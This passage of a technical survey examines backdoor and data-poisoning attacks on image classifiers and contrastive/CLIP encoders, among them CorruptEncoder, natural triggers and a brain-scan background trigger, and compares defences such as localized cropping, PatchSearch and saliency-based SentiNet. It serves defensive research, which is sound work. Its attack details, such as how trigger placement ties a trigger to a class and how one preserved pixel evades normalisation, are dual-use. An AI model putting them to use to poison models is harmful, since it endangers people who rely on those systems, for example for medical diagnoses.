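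Size had a larger effect than the poisoning rate. With a black square in the bottom right corner and 1% of CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) for ResNet rose from 40% to more than 90% when the square grew from 6% to 8% of the image's width. The larger square covers only 0.64% of the image's area. Li and colleagues used a slightly larger patch, about 9% of the width. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can learn a patch of this size almost anywhere in a CIFAR-10 image but may afterwards respond to it only in the position where it learned it.

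A trigger's colour matters mostly through its contrast with the background. A white square in the corner of an MNIST image works well, but a black one is nearly useless because the background there is already black. In the middle of the image, a square of either colour had to be large to have any effect, because it overlapped the digit.

On MNIST, the corners are reliably background and the middle is close to the digit, so the results for white squares suggest that small background triggers are easier to learn when the background is plain. The other datasets don't support a similar conclusion, because a corner of a CIFAR-10 photograph may contain a horse's hoof and the middle of a TinyImageNet photograph may be grass. Both studies measured position relative to the frame, not the object, so neither shows whether background triggers are more effective or harder to remove.

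A direct test would need a mask of the object in every image. Researchers would paste the same patch on the object in one set of images and off it in another, keeping the patch's size, contrast and distance from the centre equal. They would then train a model on each set and compare the attack success rate with and without a defence. None of the experiments in this section did this.

### Ordinary objects and scenery

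Natural triggers make the question of position more realistic, because attackers do not paste them onto pictures. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2020) gives an early example. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their model updates to a central server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a malicious participant could make the shared model label cars as birds when there was a vertically striped wall behind them. They also used green cars and cars with racing stripes as triggers. In all three cases, the attacker could use existing photographs and change only the labels. Cutting out the car would remove the wall but keep the green paint and the racing stripes.

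Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, searched for such triggers by building a graph of the objects in a dataset, linking two objects whenever they appeared in the same photographs. A good trigger often appears alongside many other objects, but those objects should rarely appear with each other, or the model may associate one of them with the target class instead. The search found jeans, chain-link fences and doormats, among others, in ImageNet, and wheels, jeans and chairs in Open Images, which has more labelled objects per picture.

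They then trained ten-class models in which 20% of the training images contained the trigger object and had the target label. On ImageNet, the average ASR was 58% and clean accuracy was 70%, compared with 81% without a backdoor. On Open Images, the ASR was 68% and clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79%. These attacks are weaker and more visible than most patch attacks. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might well notice a drop of 7 to 11 points. In an earlier experiment with a bright sticker and a carefully assembled dataset, the same poisoning rate gave an ASR of 84% and a clean accuracy of 89%.

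Existing defences still did poorly. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class, identified the target class in 16% of the models. STRIP, which checks how predictions change when the defender alters the image, caught 4% of the poisoned images. Spectral signatures flagged 65% of the poisoned training images, but retraining without them reduced the ASR by only 4% on average. SentiNet, which uses saliency maps, found the trigger in 56.9% of poisoned images, but its results varied widely between datasets. Wenger and colleagues did not test background removal.

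Background removal might be difficult for some of the listed triggers because they overlap or touch the subject. A chain-link fence was the trigger for one group of classes that included tigers, cougars and Arctic foxes, and in zoo photographs the fence is often in front of the animal. A mask that follows the animal's outline would keep the wires that cross its body. Most of the classes with a doormat as the trigger were dogs. The doormat is part of the background, but a dog on a doormat touches it, so any margin around the dog would contain some of it. Jeans were a trigger for clogs and mopeds, and for clogs the mask might have to separate the shoe from the leg above it.

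Flipping the image would probably not help against triggers such as a fence or a pair of jeans. These objects vary in position and size between photographs, so the model has already learned to respond to them in many places.

### Triggers that never appear in the training images

Unlike the attacks above, the one studied in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) does not put the trigger in the training images. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label a cat as a fox when there is a tennis ball in the picture. The attacker photographs cats with tennis balls, then makes faint changes to some ordinary photographs of foxes. The attacker chooses these changes so that training on the altered fox photographs pushes the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the cat-and-ball photographs labelled "fox" would. The altered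 photographs still show foxes, so their labels are correct.

The training images do not contain the ball, so removing their backgrounds would not remove it. The faint changes can also lie on the fox, and a cut-out would keep those. At test time, a cut-out could still remove the ball from the picture of the cat if the mask excluded the ball.

The tennis ball attack was fairly weak. Dao and colleagues tried five target animals, altering 10% of the target class's images by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, and the attack success rate (ASR) was between 10.3% and 36.3%. With the same settings, a sunglasses trigger in a face recognition task reached 97.8% to 100% across five pairs of people. Dao and colleagues suggest that sunglasses hide the eyes and nose, which the model needs to recognise the person, whereas the ball leaves the cat's features visible. The two tasks used different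 networks and data, so the trigger may not account for the whole gap.

Dao and colleagues classified each trigger in the face data as on or off the face, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives the ASR in percent for two pairs of people, with changes limited to about half the previous size.

| Trigger | Position | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face mask | On the face | 93.7 | 58.5 |
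| Fake beard | On the face | 71.1 | 97.8 |
| Sunglasses | On the face | 46.6 | 25.3 |
| Headband | On the face | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Sticker | On the face | 0.0 | 65.1 |
| Hat | Off the face | 62.8 | 19.7 |
| Earrings | Off the face | 10.8 | 1.6 |

The strongest trigger for each pair was on the face, but a hat did better than sunglasses for the first pair, and a headband on the face hardly worked. Only two triggers were off the face, which is too few to draw conclusions from, and neither was really part of the scenery. What the trigger hides and how much it resembles the target person's usual appearance seem to matter at least as much as its position.

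Before training, Dao and colleagues used a face detector to crop every photograph to the face, which removed most of the background. This crude form of separation did not stop an attack that used sunglasses as the trigger.

An everyday object can also become a trigger by accident. In one test, the target person wore black eyeglasses in most of the training photographs. Although nobody had poisoned the training data, a ResNet-50 misidentified another person as the target in 26% of the photographs where that person wore sunglasses. Ordinary objects can unintentionally activate a planted backdoor too. In a model whose trigger was a fake beard, objects resembling the beard activated the backdoor in about half of the test photographs. An attacker who chooses an everyday object as the trigger risks revealing the backdoor this way, so Wenger and colleagues excluded human features such as hands from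 their list of triggers.

It isn't clear that natural triggers defeat existing defences in general. Spectral signatures had little effect on the attacks that Wenger and colleagues tested, but in one of the face experiments it removed 97% of the poisoned images and reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to zero. It also discarded about a fifth of the clean images.

### A black background as the trigger

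A trigger can also be the entire background. In brain scans, the area around the head is uniformly black, with a pixel value of 0. In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) changed every 0 to a 1 in some scans without a tumour and labelled those scans "tumour". The poisoned scans made up 10% of the data, and people can't see the change. Three quite different networks, a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and an EfficientNet, all learned the backdoor, with an ASR of 100%. Their best accuracy on validation images was between 98% and 99%.

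Nikulins and colleagues did not test an object cut-out, but the effect of a perfect one would depend on r, the value that fills the space around the brain. If r is 0, the background becomes black again and the trigger disappears. Clean scans don't change, since their background was already 0, so the cut-out would not reduce accuracy, unlike the black fill in the ImageNet-9 experiments.

If r is 1, the defence reproduces the trigger. Every healthy scan that passes through it then looks poisoned, and the model would presumably report a tumour each time. A brighter fill could have the same effect. When Nikulins and colleagues changed the background to 2 instead of 1, the model became more confident in the false diagnosis for some scans where it had been less than certain. They did not report values much higher than 2, so the effect of a mid-grey fill is unclear. Inpainting is also risky, because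 the software may copy 1s into the gap from any altered background that remains.

A standard preprocessing step can remove this trigger without any mask. Many systems rescale each image so that its darkest pixel becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 1. Suppose the brightest pixel in a poisoned scan has a value of 200. The background then becomes

(1 − 1) / (200 − 1) = 0

just as in a clean scan. Nikulins and colleagues turned this step off for their experiments, and they point out that leaving a single pixel at 0 would get around it. The darkest value is then 0, so the background becomes 1/200, or 0.005, and remains different from that of a clean scan.

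A cut-out that removes only part of the background may not be enough. In a related test, Nikulins and colleagues took 25 poisoned scans and set their pixels to 0 in small batches, starting with those a saliency map ranked most important. The model's confidence fell only after a delay, which suggests that the remaining altered background could still activate the backdoor. Every part of the background carries this trigger, so a loose mask always keeps some of it, whereas it would keep a sticker only if the sticker were in the part left behind. The attack also changed any pixels inside the brain that were 0. A cut-out would keep those, but there are probably too few to matter.

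In the same study, Nikulins and colleagues collected 335 photographs of skin lesions with pen marks nearby, 294 of them benign, and labelled them all "malignant". The trained model classified 96% of test images with pen marks as malignant. It also classified a completely white image as malignant, with 100% confidence, although white has no obvious connection to pen marks. A defender who cut out each lesion and put it on a white background might therefore push the model towards that diagnosis. Defenders should check what the model outputs for the fill alone before using it.

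### Are background triggers harder to defend against?

One reason to expect triggers in the background in clean-label attacks is that the object stays intact, so the picture looks normal and its label plausible. But in an attack that changes the labels, an intact object makes the poisoned images easier to spot. A clearly visible sheep with the wrong label is an obvious mistake, while a wrong name on a face behind a mask and sunglasses is harder to notice because the face could belong to several people.

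A better argument is that the background offers more room and variety. If the animal fills a quarter of the picture, the attacker can use the other three quarters, and larger triggers are easier for a model to learn. The trigger can also be an object that belongs in the scene, such as a fence. Defences that search for a small, strange pattern tend to miss such a trigger, and some defences that test a picture region by region exempt large regions.

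The background may also help the classifier, as it did in the ImageNet-9 experiments. A defender who keeps it for accuracy also keeps any trigger the attacker put there. In the brain scans, however, the background contains no information about the tumour, so removing it does not reduce accuracy.

The argument about room and variety applies only to defences that look for the trigger. An object cut-out has to find the object instead, and it removes everything else, whether that is a small sticker or an entire wall. Large or ordinary triggers therefore pose no special problem, as long as they don't overlap or touch the object.

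Removing a background trigger also leaves the object undamaged. If the trigger is a fence behind a wolf, the whole wolf is still visible after the fence is removed. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, a defender who removes it still has no picture of the eyes. Inpainting can generate eyes, but they won't be that person's, and the model may still give the wrong answer.

An intact object may also weaken the attack, because the image still contains everything needed to classify it correctly. Dao and colleagues explain the poor results with the tennis ball this way. The effect can't be very strong in general, though, because altering the black background gave an ASR of 100% even though it left every nonzero pixel of brain tissue unchanged.

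Whether a background trigger is harder to deal with than one on the animal depends on the defence. It is probably harder if the farm relies on people checking its training images, or on software that searches for small patterns, especially if the labels are correct. It should be easier if the farm has accurate masks and has trained its classifier on cut-outs. The difficult cases for cut-outs are background triggers that touch the animal, such as a fence in front of it or a mat it is lying on.

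## Triggers beside the object in pre-training data: CorruptEncoder and localized cropping

Many image classifiers now start from an encoder (a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers) that someone else has trained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures from the web. An attacker can plant a backdoor without falsifying any labels, by posting pictures in which a trigger lies beside an object. The most common kind of pre-training can tie the trigger to the object, and any classifier built on the encoder then inherits the backdoor. Removing everything except the object from the training pictures would, in principle, stop the backdoor from forming.

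### Contrastive learning and CLIP

Contrastive learning trains an encoder on two random crops of each photograph, usually also flipped, blurred or recoloured. The encoder turns each crop into a feature vector, a list of numbers. Training adjusts the encoder so that crops of the same photograph have similar vectors and crops of different photographs have dissimilar ones.

Let a and b be the vectors of two crops of one photograph, and let each n be the vector of a crop from another photograph. A common form of the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

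loss = −log [ exp(sim(a, b)/τ) / (exp(sim(a, b)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(a, n)/τ)) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when a is much closer to b than to any n. Some methods, such as BYOL, leave out the other photographs and only make the vectors of matching crops more similar.

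One crop of a dog may show its head and the other its tail. To give both crops similar vectors, the encoder has to learn features associated with dogs in general, which later help a classifier recognise dogs. The farm from the earlier examples could download such an encoder, leave it unchanged, and train a small classifier on its vectors with a few hundred labelled photographs. The classifier could have a backdoor even if all those photographs were clean.

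CLIP applies the same idea to pictures with captions. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture's vector is closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. CLIP can then classify a picture by checking whether its vector is closer to that of "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a wolf".

The scale of this training makes poisoning hard to notice. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) are sure that nobody inspected the billion public Instagram images used to train one encoder.

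### How cropping ties a trigger to an object

Suppose some web photographs show a dog and, a short distance away, a sticker on a wall. When two random crops are taken from the same photograph, sometimes one will contain only part of the dog and the other only the sticker and some wall. Training moves the two crops' vectors closer together. After enough such pairs, the encoder gives the sticker a vector close to those of dogs, and a classifier built on the encoder may output "dog" for a wolf with the sticker behind it.

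Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, designed an attack around this effect and named it CorruptEncoder. Their analysis uses two probabilities for square crops with sides of length s. The first, p1, is the chance that a crop lies entirely within the object. The second, p2, is the chance that a crop contains the whole trigger and none of the object. For an image of width W and height H and an object of width w and height h,

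p1 = (w − s)(h − s) / [(W − s)(H − s)]

p2 = (Δw − s)(Δh − s) / [(W − s)(H − s)]

where Δw and Δh are the width and height of the area that the second kind of crop can cover without touching the object or leaving the image.

Take an image 400 pixels wide and 200 high. The dog fills the left half, a 40 by 40 pixel sticker is in the centre of the right half, and the crops are 100 by 100. The top left corner of a crop can be anywhere in an area of 300 by 100 pixels. For the crop to stay within the dog, the corner has to be in an area of 100 by 100, so

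p1 = (100 × 100) / (300 × 100) = 1/3

For the crop to contain the whole sticker, its left edge has to be between 220 and 280 pixels from the left of the image, and its top edge between 20 and 80 pixels from the top. None of these positions touches the dog. That gives an area of 60 by 60, so

p2 = (60 × 60) / (300 × 100) = 0.12

The chance that the first crop shows only the dog and the second shows the sticker without the dog is 1/3 × 0.12 = 0.04. Either crop can be the one with the dog, so 8% of all pairs split this way.

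If a defender keeps only the dog, no crop can contain the sticker, so p2 is 0 and the product is 0 whatever the value of p1. The mask needn't be very tight. The sticker starts 80 pixels from the dog, so a margin of 20 or even 50 pixels would still exclude it.

Real crops vary in size. The product averages about 0.022 over all sizes up to the height of this image, or 0.045 if the order of the crops doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues trained for 200 passes through the data, so at the higher rate one such picture would supply about nine pairs that match the dog with the sticker.

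### A complication from an earlier attack

This account doesn't fit every attack on contrastive learning. In the first one, SSL-Backdoor, Saha and colleagues pasted a coloured square at random positions on photographs of the target class. To test whether the attack worked because only one of the two crops contained the square, they controlled where the square appeared. When it could appear in both crops, the backdoored classifier assigned 461 of 4,950 triggered images to the target class, an ASR of 9.3%. When it could appear in only one, the number fell to 52, not far above the 23 for a clean model.

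Their explanation is that the square looks the same in both crops, so the encoder can match the crops by detecting it. Because the square occurs only with the target class, the encoder learns to treat it as a feature of that class.

The two findings are compatible if the content of the crops matters. In SSL-Backdoor, the crop with the square usually also shows part of the dog or its surroundings, so the encoder can match it to the other crop without using the square. In the worked example, one crop has the dog and the other has the sticker, and little else connects them. Zhang and colleagues criticise SSL-Backdoor on similar grounds.

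The difference matters to a defender because a square pasted at random over a photograph of a dog will often land on the dog and remain in the cut-out. The triggers in CorruptEncoder never overlap the object, so an accurate cut-out removes them.

In both accounts, the backdoor comes from matching two crops, and other results support this. Saha and colleagues found that SSL-Backdoor had little effect on two older methods, Jigsaw and RotNet, which train an encoder to solve puzzles about a single picture, though those encoders were much less accurate. The attack was also weak against masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. It raised the number of misclassified images only from 13 to 82, compared with an average of 1,442 for BYOL.

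### How well CorruptEncoder worked

Zhang and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-18 with MoCo-v2, a widely used contrastive method, on a random 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They added 650 poisoned images, 0.5% of the data, and used a 40 by 40 pixel patch of random colours as the trigger. They then trained classifiers on the encoder's vectors for four tasks: classifying the same 100 classes, 100 different ImageNet classes, breeds of pets, and kinds of flowers. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over three runs.

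| Task | SSL-Backdoor | CTRL | PoisonedEncoder | CorruptEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ImageNet classes | 5.5 | 28.8 | 76.7 | 96.2 |
| Other ImageNet classes | 14.3 | 20.5 | 53.2 | 89.9 |
| Pets | 4.6 | 35.4 | 45.8 | 72.1 |
| Flowers | 1.0 | 18.0 | 44.4 | 89.0 |

CTRL hides an invisible trigger in the frequencies of the whole picture, so separating the object from the background does not remove it. PoisonedEncoder uses visible patches, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its uneven results to the encoder, which tends to associate the trigger with the background that recurs around the object instead of with the object itself. CorruptEncoder barely changed clean accuracy, which was 61.2% on the second task, compared with 60.8% for an encoder without a backdoor.

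CorruptEncoder did less well in a later comparison. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger version, CorruptEncoder+, on ImageNet-100 with 300 training passes instead of 200. Its ASR was 55.1% with MoCo-v2 but only 20.4% with BYOL, while SSL-Backdoor reached 50.9% and 70.2% respectively. In their runs, CorruptEncoder's ASR often reached 60 to 80% within the first 50 to 100 passes before falling. Chen and colleagues suspect that later training weakens the association between the trigger and the object. The 96.2% is therefore probably not typical of every contrastive method or training schedule, although an ASR of 20% would still be a serious problem.

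Zhang and colleagues also adapted the attack to CLIP, with 500 poisoned pairs among half a million. In this version, the caption can replace the second crop. If a picture contains the trigger and its caption names the target class, training pulls the trigger's vector towards the class name, even if the picture doesn't show that class. An earlier attack by Carlini and Terzis relied on this alone. It reached an ASR of 94 to 96% for street signs and ski masks but almost 0% for Rottweilers, Komondors and lorikeets, because the data had few captioned pictures of these animals and the encoder never properly learned to link their names to their appearance. CorruptEncoder also uses poisoned pairs to link the name to the object, and reached 57%, 60.9% and 89% on the three animals.

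A cut-out is harder to apply to such pairs. With no dog in the picture, a main-object detector has to select something else, and a brightly coloured patch is an obvious candidate. If the segmentation does remove the patch, the remaining picture has the wrong caption, which is fairly harmless noise.

### Changing how the crops are made

Because the attack depends on how images are cropped, Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence called localized cropping. It takes the first crop at random, enlarges that region by a fraction δ, and takes the second crop from within the enlarged region. The two crops are therefore close together and usually both contain the object, both contain the trigger, or both contain neither.

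They compared it with several alternatives on the second task, which uses different ImageNet classes. In the table, CA is clean accuracy, and all figures are percentages.

| Defence | ASR, no attack | ASR, CorruptEncoder | ASR, CorruptEncoder+ | CA, no attack | CA, CorruptEncoder | CA, CorruptEncoder+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 89.9 | 97.8 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| ContrastiveCrop | 0.4 | 90.8 | 98.5 | 61.3 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
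| Random cropping only | 0.3 | 69.3 | 75.7 | 44.2 | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| No random cropping | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 32.4 | 31.1 | 31.9 |
| CompRess, 5% clean data | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 49.9 |
| CompRess, 20% clean data | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 58.2 | 58.7 | 58.6 |
| Localized cropping, δ = 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 56.2 | 56.3 | 56.1 |

Localized cropping stops the attack and lowers accuracy by about five percentage points. Turning off random cropping also stops it, but nearly halves the accuracy. In the "random cropping only" setting, Zhang and colleagues turned off the other alterations, such as blurring. This reduced the ASR somewhat, which they attribute to the classifier becoming worse at recognising the object itself.

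CompRess trains a new encoder to imitate the suspect one, using only clean pictures. Because these pictures don't contain the trigger, the new encoder doesn't learn to react to it. With 20% clean data, CompRess was more accurate than localized cropping, but it requires a large set of pictures that the defender knows to be clean, which someone who collects images from the web usually doesn't have.

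Localized cropping probably loses accuracy because distant crops are useful. They teach the encoder that a head and a tail belong to the same animal. A larger δ brings back some of this, and the attack comes back with it:

| δ | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 56.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 58.5 | 17.1 |
| 0.5 | 61.0 | 84.1 |
| No limit | 61.2 | 89.9 |

The rise is surprisingly steep. In the worked example, suppose δ = 0.5 lengthens each side of a 100-pixel crop by 50 pixels, 25 in each direction. A second crop could then extend at most 25 pixels past the first, but the sticker starts 80 pixels from the dog. A crop showing only the dog could never be paired with one that contains the sticker, so judging by p1 and p2, the attack should fail. In the experiment it succeeded 84.1% of the time. The positions in the experiment varied, but other kinds of pairs probably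 contribute too, such as one crop with the edge of the dog and some wall and another with the same wall and part of the sticker. A cut-out would also prevent these pairs, because it removes the sticker from every crop.

Localized cropping also assumes that the object and the trigger are apart. If the sticker were on the dog's collar, two nearby crops could easily contain both. The table covers only CorruptEncoder and CorruptEncoder+, so it doesn't show how localized cropping performs against a trigger on the object.

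### The localisation box that contained the trigger

ContrastiveCrop is the defence in the table that comes closest to separating object from background, but it did not stop either attack. It was designed to produce better training pairs rather than to improve security. Ordinary random crops sometimes contain only sky or grass, so ContrastiveCrop draws a box around the meaningful part of the picture and takes both crops from inside it. This improved clean accuracy slightly but left the ASR at 90.8% for CorruptEncoder and 98.5% for CorruptEncoder+. Zhang and colleagues explain that, after an initial warm-up period, the box contained both the object and the trigger.

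ContrastiveCrop has a similar weakness to saliency maps from a suspect classifier. It locates the object with the encoder being trained, and that encoder is learning from poisoned images. A sticker with unusual colours that helps to match crops is likely to stand out as much as the dog. If the box includes both, random crops inside it can still pair the dog with the sticker.

The box's shape makes this worse because a rectangle around a dog and a sticker also includes the wall between them, whereas a mask can follow the dog's outline. But a precise outline wouldn't help if the method marked the sticker as part of the meaningful region. Saliency-guided cropping is therefore unsafe when the saliency comes from a model trained on the suspect data. Cropping with masks from an independent segmentation model might still be safe, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

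### Searching the training set for the trigger

A saliency map can be more useful for finding the trigger than for finding the object. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) developed PatchSearch, which uses saliency maps to find poisoned images, then deletes them before the final training run.

The defender first trains an encoder on the suspect data and sorts the images into 1,000 clusters of similar vectors. Poisoned images tend to fall in the same cluster because they share the trigger. Grad-CAM normally requires a classifier, but it can treat the clusters as classes and show which part of an image puts it in its cluster. PatchSearch cuts out the most important square and pastes it onto 1,000 other images. The poison score is the number of those images that move to the original image's cluster, which is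 high for a trigger and low for an ordinary patch such as a dog's ear.

To save time, PatchSearch scores a few images per cluster, drops the least suspicious clusters and repeats, examining only about 6% of the training set. It then trains a small classifier on the 20 highest-scoring patches and uses it to find the remaining poisoned images. This found about 98% of them in tests with SSL-Backdoor. Roughly half of the images it removed were clean, but too few to matter much.

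Tejankar and colleagues also tested i-CutMix, which pastes pieces of other training images onto each image during training. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent, when SSL-Backdoor poisons 0.5% of the data.

| Encoder and method | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo-v3 | 70.6 / 34.5 | 75.6 / 4.9 | 70.2 / 0.8 | 75.2 / 0.4 |
| ResNet-18, MoCo-v2 | 50.0 / 14.2 | 55.4 / 2.5 | 49.7 / 0.8 | 55.3 / 0.6 |
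| ResNet-18, BYOL | 66.5 / 42.0 | 67.0 / 7.4 | 66.4 / 0.7 | 66.8 / 0.5 |

PatchSearch stopped this attack with almost no loss of accuracy, and i-CutMix improved accuracy. In one test, pasting in pieces of other images, as i-CutMix does, cut the number of triggered images assigned to the target class from 1,412 to 268. Black boxes reduced it only to 1,333, and random noise did not reduce it at all. Tejankar and colleagues believe that the pasted pieces make the encoder rely on the whole picture instead of one small patch. Blanking out random areas evidently doesn't have that effect. A cut-out with a black fill differs from random blanking because it is meant to remove the trigger itself.

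Zhang and colleagues found that PatchSearch caught 83.7% of the SSL-Backdoor images but only 37.1% of the CorruptEncoder images. That would leave about 409 of the 650 poisoned images in the training set, which is probably enough for the attack to work, although they did not report the ASR after filtering. They think the varied backgrounds around the trigger make these images harder to find. When they replaced the patch with a large, faint trigger beside the object, PatchSearch caught 17 of the 650. Tejankar and colleagues had already acknowledged this limit, since their method assumes a patch smaller than the objects in the picture. An object cut-out would avoid both difficulties, because it doesn't have to recognise the trigger.

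The farm could also retrain the whole downloaded encoder on its own clean photographs instead of only adding a classifier on top. In Tejankar and colleagues' test, this lowered the ASR from 34.5% to about 14%, so it isn't a sufficient defence.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Most of the newer defences change how images are cropped, filter the training data or check incoming images. Chen and colleagues tested their own attack, which also relies on random crops, with every crop required to cover at least 80% of the image. The ASR fell from 82.3% to 0.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9%. Localized cropping reduced accuracy far less in Zhang and colleagues' tests, though against a different attack. Chen and colleagues also found that detectors that worked on the small images of CIFAR-10 did badly on ImageNet-100. The score of one detector, DeDe, fell from 0.87 to 0.58, where 0.5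 is no better than guessing.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters image-text training data without first training a model on it. It uses separate, publicly available encoders to find the nearest neighbours of each picture and each caption. If many captions share a phrase but their pictures have little in common, it treats those pairs as suspicious. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones, and in 13 of them the attack's success rate afterwards was 1% or less. It failed against some attacks designed to evade it, and it removed clean pairs from data that contained no poison. Because it depends on captions, it can't filter the picture-only data that MoCo-v2 learns from.

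*DEFUSE* (2026) describes a way to check incoming pictures for triggers when the encoder may be backdoored. It uses a generative model to reconstruct each picture from the encoder's vector, then compares the meaning of the reconstruction with that of the original. If a photograph of a wolf is reconstructed as a dog, the photograph probably contains a trigger. Other defences repair a trained CLIP model or test the pictures it receives.

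### Cutting out objects before pre-training

None of these defences removes the background from the pre-training images, so no experiment has tested the calculation that p2 falls to 0. The closest evidence is the background-augmentation study mentioned earlier, which did not involve backdoors.

Contrastive learning may tolerate mask errors better than training on false labels does. If segmentation failed to remove the trigger from one in ten of the 650 poisoned images, the remaining 65 would be about 0.05% of the training set. SSL-Backdoor had almost no effect at that rate in Saha and colleagues' tests, while the attack with black-framed glasses, which used labels, needed only a fifth of that share. However, CorruptEncoder might still work at 0.05%, and image-text training may be far more fragile. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which corrupting one millionth of the data made a model misclassify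 a chosen picture.

A plain cut-out would also waste a lot of training. In the worked example, removing the background leaves the right half of the image blank, so a third of all 100-pixel crops would contain only grey fill. Much of the encoder's training would then consist of matching dogs with blank crops. Cropping the image to the dog before taking the random crops would avoid most of this.

Choosing which object to keep is harder in pre-training images than in the farm's own photographs, because pre-training images have no labels and many show several objects or none in particular. In a photograph of a beach or a kitchen, it is hard to say what a cut-out should keep. Zhang and colleagues also pre-trained on SUN397, a collection of such scenes, and CorruptEncoder still reached an ASR of 93.2% with MoCo-v2.

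A defender could instead use masks from an independent model only to choose the crops, taking both from the same object or both from the background. The encoder would then pair the sticker with the wall rather than the dog, and could still learn from the scenery. This version of localized cropping would restrict crops by the object's outline instead of by distance. It might lose less accuracy, because the two crops could be as far apart as the dog's head and tail, but it would not protect against a sticker on the dog.

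## Finding the trigger by saliency map: SentiNet, Februus and Sancdifi

PatchSearch, the defence for encoders, uses saliency maps to find triggers in a training set. Someone who downloads a classifier has no training set to search, but can compute a saliency map for each new picture and test or remove the region it highlights before trusting the classifier's output. This separates the trigger from everything else rather than the object from its background, so it might also work when the trigger is on the object.

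### How Grad-CAM and RISE work

Grad-CAM uses the classifier's last convolutional layer. That layer turns the picture into a stack of feature maps, which are small grids of numbers that are high wherever a certain feature, such as fur or a sharp corner, appears. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of feature map k at row i and column j, Z the number of positions in the grid, and y the classifier's raw score for the class it predicted. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight:

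w_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

The derivative measures how strongly y would respond to a small rise in that one value. Its average over the grid, w_k, is positive if the feature counts in favour of the class and negative if it counts against it. The saliency map is then

S(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j))

The sum is large where the picture strongly shows features that favour the class. Taking the maximum with 0 discards the places that count against the class. The defender then divides the map by its highest value, so that its values run from 0 to 1, and stretches it to the size of the picture.

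Suppose the farm's backdoored classifier receives an image of a wolf in front of the stickered fence and outputs "dog". One feature map responds to the sticker, with a value of 5 there and a weight of 0.9. Another responds to fur, with a value of 4 on the wolf and a weight of 0.3, because fur is also evidence of a dog. The saliency map is 4.5 at the sticker and 1.2 at the wolf, or 1 and 0.27 after dividing by the maximum. A defender who uses a threshold of 0.7 would mark only the sticker, but a threshold of 0.15 would also mark the wolf.

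Grad-CAM needs access to the classifier's internals, but RISE needs only its output scores. RISE makes many copies of the picture with random parts hidden and runs the classifier on each. Every pixel then gets the average score of the copies in which it was visible. If the score for "dog" is 0.95 whenever the sticker is visible and 0.05 otherwise, the sticker's pixels get 0.95. If half of each copy is hidden, the sticker is visible in about half of the copies that show any other given part of the fence, so that part gets about 0.5.

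### Keeping or removing the marked region

On clean photographs, these maps usually mark the object. May, Tatro and colleagues (2023), in *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks*, show RISE maps that highlight the body of a frog and the petals of a flower. When they pasted a trigger onto the pictures, the strongest response moved to the trigger. What happens next depends on whether the defender keeps the marked region or removes it:

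| Picture | Marked region | If the defender keeps only that region | If the defender removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, no sticker | Wolf | "Wolf" | The wolf is gone |
| Wolf and sticker | Sticker | "Dog" | "Wolf" |

Keeping the marked region therefore keeps the trigger. Removing the region is right for triggered pictures but can ruin clean ones. The defender doesn't know which pictures are triggered, and almost all of them will normally be clean, so a defence that removes the region needs to limit the damage to clean pictures. SentiNet, Februus and Sancdifi each do this differently.

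### SentiNet: testing the region on other pictures

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) proposed testing the region marked by the saliency map before deciding what to do with the picture. The method was meant to catch any small object that an attacker can reuse on many pictures, including backdoor triggers and adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that fool a model that has no backdoor.

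SentiNet first refines the map. In one example from the paper, which uses a face recognition model with a trigger, the Grad-CAM map for the predicted person covered both the trigger and the real face. To remove the face from the map, SentiNet cuts the picture into segments with selective search, an older segmentation algorithm, and classifies each segment. It takes the two most confident classes other than the original prediction, draws a Grad-CAM map for each, and subtracts these from the original map. In the farm example, a segment with the wolf but no sticker should be classified as "wolf". The "wolf" map covers the animal, so subtracting it from the "dog" map leaves the sticker.

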